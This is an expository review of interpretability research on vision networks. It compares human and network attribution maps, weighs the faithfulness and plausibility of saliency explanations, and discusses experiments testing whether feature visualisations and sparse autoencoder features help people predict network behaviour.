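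If people are right on 85% of the trials that expose the cat's ears and on 70% of those that expose its flank, the ears are more useful. This comparison doesn't depend on which parts people think they use. But it requires a great many trials, and averaging the results for each region separately can hide a region that helps only in combination with another.

The smallest recognisable crops that Ullman and colleagues collected in 2016 come closest to showing what people need to recognise an object. If trimming a thin strip from a crop makes most people fail, they needed something in that strip when the rest of the photograph was missing. They may not need it when they can see the full photograph, because a different crop would also let them recognise the object.

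These methods can therefore produce different maps for the same person and the same cat. The person may look at the cat's flank because it is in the middle of the image, point to the face when asked what matters, and still recognise the cat at once when a cushion hides its face.

### Pointing as a game

The largest collection of maps showing which parts of an image people rely on comes from asking people to mark those parts. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from two online games. In Clicktionary, one player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe replaces the second player with a network, VGG-16, which made it possible to cover 196,499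 ImageNet photographs instead of 200. The finished map shows the probability that a player clicked each pixel. Players mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. Fel notes that players largely ignored the background.

Fel and colleagues compared these maps with simple gradient maps from 84 networks. They chose gradients because the method works the same way for every network and has no settings to adjust. For each photograph they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps. They averaged the results and divided by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players:

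score = average rank correlation between human and network maps / 0.66

Suppose there are only five regions. People rank them face, ears, body, tail, sofa, and a network that goes by fur ranks them body, ears, tail, face, sofa. The network puts the face three places lower than people do, the body two places higher and the tail one place higher, and agrees on the other two. With n regions and differences in rank d, the correlation is

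ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6(9 + 4 + 1) / 120 = 0.30

and dividing by 0.66 gives a score of 0.45, or 45%. In the real comparison, the rankings covered thousands of pixels.

DenseNet121 had the highest score, 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the study, classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored 22%. BagNet-33 also scored 22%, with an accuracy of 63%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people tended to fall as accuracy rose.

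Some of the agreement reflects where photographers place the object rather than how it is recognised. They usually put it near the middle, so the average of all the ClickMe maps is a blob in the centre. When Fel and colleagues used this blob as the map for every photograph, it matched people's maps at least as well as 42 of the 84 networks' maps did.

The percentages also overstate how close the networks came to the best possible agreement. The 0.66 measures agreement between two halves of the players, but the networks' maps were compared with the average over all players, which is less noisy. The standard correction for halving the data raises the reliability from 0.66 to about 0.80, and the square root of that gives a noise ceiling of about 0.89. DenseNet121's correlation of 0.25 is 28% of that ceiling. The correction lowers every network's percentage by the same factor, so the ranking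 doesn't change.

ClickMe players were paired with a network, VGG-16, so they could have learned to click on whatever helped it. This can't fully explain the trade-off between accuracy and agreement, because the Clicktionary maps, which came from pairs of people, showed a similar one.

### Using the same regions in the same way

Two observers might agree that the face matters and still use it differently. Fel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 199 people judged whether photographs showed an animal. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had considered important and filled the rest with scrambled noise. People saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had to answer within 550. The researchers then plotted people's and networks' accuracy against the share of important pixels revealed and compared how quickly the curves rose.

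Again, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match people less well. An ordinary vision transformer (ViT) needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach a comparable level. BagNet-33 matched the human curve most closely, even though it processes only small patches and, unlike people, cannot combine them into an outline. A similar curve is therefore weak evidence that a network and a person combine the visible parts in the same way. The curve shows how fast evidence accumulates as more of the object appears, and different ways of combining that evidence can produce the same rate.

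### Training networks on human maps

Fel and colleagues also developed the neural harmonizer, a training procedure that rewards a network for having gradient maps like people's. If g is the network's gradient map for a photograph and h is the ClickMe map, the network learns by reducing

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ [z(Pᵢ(g))]⁺ − [z(Pᵢ(h))]⁺ ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map, by a greater amount for each higher i. Adding up the results makes the maps match in their broad layout as well as in detail.
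- z subtracts the map's average and divides by its standard deviation. Click frequencies of 0, 0.2 and 0.7 and gradients of 0, 0.0002 and 0.0007 become identical, so only the pattern counts.
- The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to regions of above-average importance in at least one of the maps.
- The bars measure the distance between the two results.
- The classification loss is the usual penalty for giving the wrong label. It is the only one of the two that applies to photographs without a ClickMe map.
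- The last term discourages large weights θ, a common precaution against memorising the training images.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the map and the size of the weights count.

This procedure raised the ViT's score from 28.7% to 72.6% on photographs it had not trained on, and raised its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNet improved mostly in agreement. When Fel and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with the same recipe but without the harmonizer, the models only matched their published accuracy. They didn't run this check on the ViT, so some of its gain in accuracy may have come from the recipe.

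A large rise in the score is unsurprising, because the training directly optimised the gradient maps that the score measures. The harmonized ViT also responded more like people in the animal experiment, which is better evidence because it had no training for that experiment. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize the largest models of the time, such as CLIP, because of the cost, and they suspected these models might need more human maps.

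### Agreement that rises and then falls

The 2022 comparison mostly showed agreement falling as networks improved. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that agreement first rose and then fell, both with human maps and with monkey brains. On Brain-Score, more accurate networks were better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level explained roughly half of the variation in the responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

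The researchers then tested how well hundreds of networks matched neurons recorded in monkeys as they looked at different places in natural images. Of these networks, 111 classified ImageNet photographs about as well as people, and four did better. Agreement with the neurons rose with accuracy among the weaker networks but fell as accuracy increased among the stronger ones. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified the photographs better than people, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Agreement with ClickMe maps also rose and then fell with accuracy, and was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

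The amount of training data helped to predict how well the less accurate networks matched the neurons, but among the more accurate networks, data, size and architecture did not help. Linsley and colleagues conclude that networks have begun to rely on cues that people use little, including background textures and watermarks. Fel and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that further gains on ImageNet come partly from shortcuts in the photographs and from noisy labels.

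The ClickMe result could also arise because gradient maps are less accurate for newer architectures. These networks might still use the same regions as people without their maps showing it. The neural results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because comparing a network's activity with a neuron's doesn't require an attribution map.

Linsley and colleagues report a best agreement with human maps of about 50%, compared with 38% in 2022, but the difference doesn't show that networks became more humanlike in those three years. The newer study used smoothed gradients, which removes much of the speckle from a network's map. Human maps are smooth because they average many people's clicks, so smoothing can raise the correlation without any change in the network. The newer study also tested different networks, and a different one scored highest. The two figures may not be in the same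 unit either. Linsley and colleagues describe theirs as a share of the variance in human maps, but they measured agreement with a correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 explains only 25% of the variance.

But smoothing probably doesn't explain the falling part of the curve. Fel found that the trade-off between accuracy and agreement remained when the maps were shrunk by a factor of 16, which removes fine speckle from all of them.

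More recent evidence suggests that the decline depends on how networks are trained. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained hybrid networks both to classify images and to model which images are probable, and included ClickMe among their six tests. Agreement with people was highest when modeling had a weight of 0.3 and classification had 0.7. Maps from the network trained only to classify were diffuse and fragmented. With a modeling weight of 0.3, the maps were concentrated on the object, and at higher weights they became less focused again.

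The networks shared an architecture and training images, so the goal must have caused the difference. But the best weight was lower for ClickMe than for the other tests, where it ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest this is because people point to features that separate one category from another, which classification training rewards, though they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. Their networks worked on compressed photographs, so producing a map took an extra step to translate the gradients back into pixels. This makes the scores hard to compare with those of the 84 networks from 2022.

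### Faithful maps and plausible maps

These studies treat an attribution map as a measurement of the network. Most people who look at one want an explanation, so it matters both whether the map is accurate and whether it makes sense to them. The usual terms for these properties are faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility, which is how closely it matches what people would point to or accept. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces both terms to Jacovi and Goldberg. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, gives "The model focuses on what a human would focus on" as an example of what plausibility requires.

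The most common tests of faithfulness change the image and measure how the network's output changes. A deletion test gradually removes the regions that the map ranks highest and records the network's score for its original answer. Suppose the cat score starts at 0.9, and the researcher removes a quarter of the picture at each step. Following one map's ranking, the score falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the curve is about 0.31. Following another map's ranking, the score falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the area is about 0.59. The first map is more faithful by this test because it ranked the regions the score depended on higher. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked regions first, so a faithful map makes the score rise quickly.

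Both tests give the network pictures with holes, which were rare or absent in its training data. The score may fall because a black square resembles something else, or because the edges of the holes disrupt the network's processing. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, repeated their deletion tests with blur, noise and other fillings instead of black, and the trends stayed the same. The colour of the holes therefore probably did not determine the results, but all the fillings still produce unusual pictures.

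A map can also do well on a deletion test by luck, since deleting the middle of a photograph usually deletes the object. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tested explanations of vision transformers by comparing the effect of deleting the highest-ranked regions first with that of deleting the lowest-ranked first. On ImageNet, a random map scored 0.02 and a fixed blob in the centre scored 1.26. The best method, AttnLRP, scored 8.69, but another established method scored only 1.31.

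Researchers usually measure a map's plausibility, or how sensible it looks to people, by asking people for their opinion or by comparing the map with human gaze. Two maps can be about equally faithful while one is much more plausible. On photographs of Mexican buildings, AttnLRP was almost as faithful as Ayyar and colleagues' own method (0.90 against 0.92) but matched people's gaze less well on all four measures. Its maps also have a checkerboard pattern that makes them harder to read.

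### Fitting explanations to human gaze

Liu and colleagues tested whether making maps more like human gaze would also make them more faithful. They studied two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, and two object detectors, which find each object in a scene and draw a box around it. They used 144 ImageNet photographs for the classifiers. For the detectors, 76 people searched driving scenes for vehicles while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

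They first treated the gaze recordings as explanations of the networks. For the classifiers, human gaze was less faithful than Grad-CAM, which suggests that people and classifiers relied on different features. For the detectors, human gaze was more faithful than the existing maps in most of the tests, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked.

The researchers then built an adjustable method similar to Grad-CAM, with only eight numbers to learn. Four set how much the positive and negative parts of the gradients and of the network's activity counted, and four set the strength and width of two blurs. The researchers fitted these numbers to make the maps resemble human gaze, without changing the networks themselves, and tested the result on images not used in the fitting.

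For the classifiers, the new maps looked more human, with correlations above 0.7 when fitted to gaze from the explaining task, but they were slightly less faithful in most tests. For the detectors, the new maps were usually more plausible and more faithful. The table gives Liu and colleagues' figures for the detector YOLOv5s, where higher is better in every column.

| Map | Correlation with gaze | Deletion | Insertion |
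|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 0.355 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| Blur only | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| All adjustments | 0.691 | 0.566 | 0.084 |

(The deletion column measures how far the score dropped, so a larger number means a more faithful map.)

Blurring alone produced nearly all the improvement. The original maps for this detector marked very small spots, so spreading them over a whole car would help even if the detector used the car quite differently from a person. For the other detector, Faster R-CNN, the insertion score more than doubled but the deletion score got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the detector's fragmented original maps, which can distort the deletion test.

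They infer that people and detectors use similar features, which existing maps fail to capture. Results for individual images support this only weakly. On the insertion test, the correlation between how human a map looked and how faithful it was was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other. On the deletion test, it was not reliably different from zero. The task offers another possible explanation. A detector has to locate the cars, people searching for cars look at them, and the faithfulness tests altered only as much of the picture as the detected boxes covered, so any map that put its weight on the cars would do well.

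### Should an explanation look human?

Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility is as important as faithfulness, and that an explanation that is not strictly faithful may still give users valuable insights. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which isn't about vision, goes further. It proposes that explanations may serve users better if they prioritize plausibility in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Its interviewees found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and some wanted concrete examples linked to their work in care.

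This is a good argument for leaving things out and using familiar terms, since viewers can't use a map they can't read, however accurate it is. It is a much weaker argument for changing what the explanation shows. One of the experts interviewed for the same study warned that in medicine a false explanation may do more harm. Zachary Lipton made a related objection in 2018, that people can optimise explanations to satisfy a viewer, which can hide a flawed decision process.

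If a network uses the sofa in a photo to recognise a cat, a faithful map highlights the sofa. This should look wrong to viewers, which is how they discover the problem. A method that moved the highlight to the cat's face would make the map more plausible but hide the network's reliance on the sofa.

However, a map that differs from human attention doesn't always reveal a fault in the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces a way to map the evidence behind a vision-language model's answers, describes cases where the two differed but the model answered correctly. In one, the model apparently used the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. Court markings are good evidence of the sport, and although they wouldn't help if the players were in a car park, that is no reason to call the answer wrong for a photograph of an ordinary match.

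Lu and Ma (2024) argue in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* that the two goals don't have to conflict, based on tests with text classifiers. They compared how attribution methods ranked words by importance with the rankings of GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. The full rankings agreed only weakly, but on two of the three datasets, the two methods that were generally the most faithful shared over 60% of their four most important words with GPT-4. GPT-4's rankings were also more faithful than those of several attribution methods, although it had no access to the models' internals. Liu and colleagues' detectors showed the same pattern. One would expect this when a model relies on roughly what a person would, such as the word "enjoy" in a positive film review. When the model relies on something else, an explanation can't be both faithful and plausible.

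Training a network to have more plausible maps, as the harmonizer does, avoids this conflict only if the network's behaviour changes along with its maps. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) tested several ways of guiding networks towards the right regions when a shortcut was available. Training goals that directly constrained the attribution maps increased plausibility the most, while a different goal, Sufficiency, usually reduced reliance on the shortcut the most. Neither improvement implied the other. The study was not about the harmonizer, but the harmonizer's maps alone can't prove that a harmonized network has stopped using the background. Linsley and colleagues do have other evidence for the harmonizer, including a better match with neurons and more humanlike sensitivity to adversarial images.

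### Blaming the network or the map

A low score for agreement with people has at least two possible causes. The network may rely on regions that people don't use, or it may rely on the same regions while the attribution method fails to show them. Fel and colleagues took low scores as evidence about networks, which assumes that the attribution method shows the regions a network relies on. Researchers who rank attribution methods by their similarity to human gaze take low scores as evidence about the methods, which assumes that the network relies on the same regions as people. Using each conclusion to justify the other's assumption would be circular.

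Liu and colleagues found that Grad-CAM-style maps differed from human gaze for both classifiers and detectors, but they concluded that the classifiers were unlike people and that the detectors' maps were poor. Their reasoning wasn't circular because they also used deletion and insertion tests, which don't rely on human maps. If they had measured only agreement with gaze, they would have had no grounds for treating the two cases differently.

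A high score is also ambiguous. A faithful map of a humanlike network will match human maps, but so will an unfaithful map that always highlights the most prominent object. Human maps favour objects near the centre, so a method can score well by finding those objects, even if its maps reveal nothing about the network.

Some saliency methods produce convincing maps whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed completely. Maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed and still traced the object's outlines, much as a simple edge detector would. Adebayo and colleagues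 also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, and some methods again produced much the same maps as for a network trained on the correct labels.

Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks, which is reassuring for the comparisons by Fel and Liu and their colleagues. But passing shows only that a map depends in some way on the network's weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region.

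A more demanding check uses a network whose evidence the researcher already knows, such as one of Malhotra and colleagues' networks, which learned to classify photographs by a single added pixel. In a photograph of a cat, a faithful map should highlight that pixel and largely ignore the cat, so it would agree poorly with ClickMe. But such networks are unusually simple, and a method that finds one decisive pixel may still do poorly when the evidence is spread over fur, ears and background.

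### Which question a map answers

Two faithful maps of the same network can also differ because they address different questions. Elisha and colleagues classify these questions in two ways. The first is whether the map explains why the network gave an answer ("why this?") or why it gave that answer rather than another ("why this and not that?"). The second is whether the answer is a narrow class, such as a tabby, or a broad group, such as cats. The ears and whiskers may be the right regions to highlight when explaining why the network answered "cat", but they are much less useful for explaining why it answered "tabby" rather than "Persian", because both cats have them. The striped coat matters more for that question.

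Ordinary deletion tests cover only the first kind of question. They check whether removing a region lowers the tabby score, and removing the whole head might lower the scores for tabby and Persian alike. For the second kind, Elisha and colleagues remove the highlighted regions in steps of 10% and measure the area under

p(Persian) − p(tabby)

where p is the network's probability for each label. Suppose the network starts with 0.7 for tabby and 0.2 for Persian, a difference of −0.5. If removing the stripes changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, the difference rises to 0.2, and the map has found what separated the two. If removing the head changes them to 0.1 and 0.05, the difference is still negative, and the map has mostly found what they share. Three further measures cover a class against the rest of its group, a group by itself, and one group against another.

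The researchers applied these measures to ten attribution methods, four networks and three collections of photographs. Iterated Integrated Attributions came first on all four measures. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.1 on the test above, compared with 22.6 for a version of Grad-CAM and 13.5 for the weakest method. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the winning method, so a comparison by another team would be welcome. The researchers also conclude from higher scores on two of the group measures that groups are easier to explain than classes. But each measure has its own formula, so a 46 on one is not necessarily better than a 5 on another.

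The distinction between questions also matters for the ClickMe scores. ImageNet has separate labels for several kinds of cat and more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a gradient map for "tabby" partly shows what separates tabbies from other cats. A player who marks the face may be thinking only of what makes the animal a cat. The two maps could then disagree even if the network recognises cats by their faces and its map is faithful. Adding up the network's probabilities for all its cat labels before computing the gradient would bring its task closer to the player's.

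## Whether explanations help people predict a model

One way to test whether an explanation teaches people about a network is to ask them to predict the network's responses. One group sees photographs with explanations, and another sees the photographs alone. Both groups then predict how the network will respond to new photographs. If the explanation conveys how the network works, the first group should predict more accurately. This test doesn't require a definition of understanding, and an explanation that only looks convincing won't improve people's predictions.

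To test whether an explanation helps, researchers should compare the predictions of people who saw it with those of people who saw no explanation, rather than with random guesses. Suppose a network labels 90% of photographs correctly. Someone who knows nothing about networks can predict 90% of its answers by naming what is in each picture, so an explanation can improve predictions only for the other 10%. Experimenters therefore often choose photographs that the network mislabels. They may also ask people to predict something for which they have no ready answer, such as how strongly a photograph will activate one filter deep in the network.

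### Predicting a single filter

In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how well people could predict the responses of filters in a convolutional network. Participants saw images that activated a filter strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Those who had seen feature visualisations were right 82% of the time. Those who had seen ordinary photographs, included as a baseline, were right 92% of the time.

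This did not settle the matter, because feature visualisations are also supposed to show what causes a filter to respond. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs of dogs can't show whether a filter responds to the eyes or to the whole face, but a synthesised image might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that people who know the cause should be able to predict the effect of removing it. They took photographs that strongly activated a filter and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering a different place in each copy. In one copy the square reduced the filter's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. People had to say which copy activated the filter more.

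Five groups of 50 people took the test online. Four of the groups also saw nine reference images for each filter: visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The group with visualisations was right 68% of the time. The other three groups with references scored 66% to 67%, and the group with no references scored 60%.

People could reach 60% without any explanation because a square over a dog is more likely to matter than a square over the sky, whatever the filter responds to. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%, only about five points less than people scored with visualisations. Carelessness among the online participants can't explain the small benefit, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

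The squares all had the same size and shape, so one meant to hide an eye might also hide half the face. For some photographs, the two positions had similar effects on the filter, and people did better when the effects differed more. The test may therefore underestimate what visualisations convey, but the same limitations applied to the photographs they were compared with, and visualisations had no clear advantage.

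### Larger networks and harder questions

These experiments used one network from 2014. A larger network might be easier to interpret, because it has more filters and may not need to use one filter for several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units (filters or their counterparts in transformers) from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The task was the same as Borowski's.

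People were correct about 80% of the time for every network when the explanations were photographs. No newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Networks that classified more accurately, or made decisions more like people's, were no easier to interpret. Photographs again helped more than visualisations for every network where the researchers compared them. Adversarial training considerably improved a ResNet-50's visualisations, but photographs still helped more.

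The 80% score came from a test in which the two photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers made the task harder by choosing less extreme photographs, starting with those at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply when photographs served as the explanations, and almost to chance when visualisations did. People had evidently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not much about how it responds to other images.

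Another flaw in the choice between two images is that people can beat chance without knowing what strongly activates a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Guessing would have given about 50%, but people scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating photographs all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer.

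The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline and report that the order reverses, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, and dividing each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100% gives about 57% for both networks. The safer conclusion is therefore that the old test could not rank these two networks, rather than that the transformer is easier to interpret. Ruling out corn also shows some knowledge of a unit, even if it is not the kind the test was meant to measure.

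### Where a feature responds and what it represents

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. They also replaced single units with sparse autoencoder features, since a unit that responds to several unrelated things is hard to interpret even with a good explanation. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on images with category labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. All except ViT-S were about the same size.

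Using the same 559 photographs for every network, the researchers found the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responded. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the attention checks.

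The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. Then

score = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores close to 1. Suppose a feature responds only to a cat's ears, so that 80% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 95% of the pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2, or about 0.88.

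The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but a click at a random position would average only 0.35 for this feature. The scale therefore penalizes features that respond in small areas. It also doesn't correct for people clicking on the most prominent object, a strategy that worked fairly well in the experiment with squares.

The researchers measured how well CLIP matched each description to the most active parts of the nine photographs, where chance was about 0.19. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

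| Network | Click score (%) | Match to images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP (captions) | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 (images only) | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP (captions) | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

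ViT-B did better than the four newer networks on all three measures. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what the features were. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense to them would therefore have given DINOv2 the best score.

The ranking depends partly on the method that produced the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP came last with both methods, so their low rankings are more reliable.

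The test may also have favoured the networks that learned from labels. It selected the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, and a network trained to sort images into categories is likely to develop features that fit them. An autoencoder also never captures all of a network's activity. People had an easier time with ViT-B's features than with SigLIP's, but ViT-B's autoencoder accounted for 72% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 90% for SigLIP's.

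Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain why some networks scored higher. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's response was in one part of the image, which had a rank correlation of between 0.82 and 0.99 with the three measures. This makes sense, because a small bright spot over a cat's ear is easier to name than a faint glow over half the picture. But two of the measures favour concentrated features almost by construction, since one concerns where the feature responds and the other involves matching descriptions to small crops around its peak. The third measure, agreement between people, doesn't have this problem, and its correlation was the weakest, at 0.82.

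Networks whose broad similarity judgements were closer to people's, as measured with THINGS, also had features that were easier to interpret, with correlations of about 0.85. Relying on the same image regions as people had no detectable relationship with interpretability (correlations of 0.14 to 0.30). A network can therefore recognise a cat by its face, as a person would, and still encode the face in features that people find hard to interpret.

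The researchers also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a network's capability, but six networks are too few to show this. The correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. None was statistically significant, though with six data points even a fairly strong relationship could easily miss significance.

### Having a language model take the test

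Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the test for sparse autoencoder features with a five-step procedure.

1. Train an autoencoder on a network's responses to small patches of images.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square in words.
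3. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's response to each square, and ask what the feature represents.
4. Give a language model that answer and the captions from ten new images, and ask it to predict the response to each square.
5. Correlate the predicted responses with the real ones.

A correlation of 1 means the description was enough to predict the feature perfectly, and 0 means it was useless. This is the same prediction test, with a language model as the participant.

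To check the automated score against human performance, the researchers gave a simplified version of the task to 21 people and kept the results of the 16 who wrote usable descriptions. The task covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, because even that took people 25 minutes on average. People's predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model's predictions correlated at 0.66 and 0.88. Images that were easy for people also tended to be easy for the model, with a correlation of 0.62, but this is based on 14 images, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Branches and water are also easy to name, so the check gives little evidence about features that puzzle people.

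The researchers then used the automated score to compare three kinds of autoencoder on three networks and three sets of photographs. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. They were only weakly related to how well the autoencoder reconstructed the network's activity, or to an existing measure of whether a feature responds to only one kind of thing. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the usual measures without having features that people can describe.

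Which network looked most interpretable depended on the autoencoder. SigLIP scored highest on all three sets of photographs with the simplest kind, and lowest on all three with one called matching pursuit. This is a reason for caution about the ranking by Colin and colleagues, who used one kind of autoencoder throughout. The comparison between autoencoders isn't entirely fair, though, because they differed greatly in how many features they used at once. The simplest kind was hardly sparse, with about half of its features active for any patch, compared with less than 1% for matching pursuit.

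A clear feature can also score low if the captioning model leaves out the relevant detail or the language model reasons badly. The study offers a promising way to test many features with few resources, but it does not rank networks by how well people understand them.

### Different routes to the same response

A feature visualisation might help people predict a unit's activity and still give a false picture of how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for evidence of this in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They used units in the last layer, where each unit is known to represent one category. A visualisation of the cat unit and a photograph of a cat both activate that unit strongly. If the visualisation reflects how the network processes photographs, the two images should also activate similar units in earlier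 layers.

The researchers recorded the activity at each layer and calculated three correlations: between two photographs of the same category (r_same), between photographs of different categories (r_diff), and between a photograph and the visualisation for its category (r_vis). They combined these into

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A value of 1 means that the network processes the cat visualisation and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs, and a value of 0 means that it processes them no more similarly than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. The similarity was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

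Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a dreamlike image with no background has different edges and colours from a photograph. But the difference continued into layers that researchers usually describe as responding to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce responses similar to those for a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They tested only the last-layer units of one network, using one visualisation method, so the result may not apply to units in the middle of a network.

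Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit on feature visualisation, which at best finds the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses. Suppose responses range from 0 to 1. Someone who guesses 0.5 for every other image can never be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same two extreme images but very different responses in between. For example, one unit might respond to every cat, and another only to cats in a particular pose. If the same image activates both most strongly, their visualisations are identical.

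This is compatible with the experiments in which people used visualisations to predict units better than chance. The proof is about what a visualisation can guarantee for any possible network, while the experiments measured how much visualisations helped on average with a few real ones. Similarly, knowing the highest point in a country isn't enough to work out the height of any other place, but a guess that nearby places are high will usually be right, because real landscapes are fairly smooth.

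The finding about different routes is also compatible with successful prediction. A viewer who sees whiskers and pointed ears in a visualisation can guess that photographs of cats will activate the unit, because the viewer already knows what cats look like. That guess is only about which images produce which response, so it can be right even if the network gets from image to response by quite different routes. The prediction task was also very easy at first. Visualisations were almost no help once the test photographs were slightly less extreme, as one would expect of a method that shows only the peak of a unit's response.

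Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs. The prediction tests support including photographs, which helped people more than visualisations did in two studies and about as much in the third, the experiment with squares. However, people in that experiment did no better with a mixture of the two than with either alone.

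### When attribution maps help

Attribution maps are meant to explain a network's answer to a particular image, so tests of them usually ask people to predict the answer or to judge whether it is right. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 such studies from 52 publications. Forty-seven of the studies compared people who saw maps with people who didn't. Maps improved performance in 55% of those, made no difference in 70% and made it worse in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies found different effects in different conditions.

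These counts don't measure the size of the effects. Müller also included weak studies to cover as many situations as possible, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests. The pattern across tasks is more informative than the totals.

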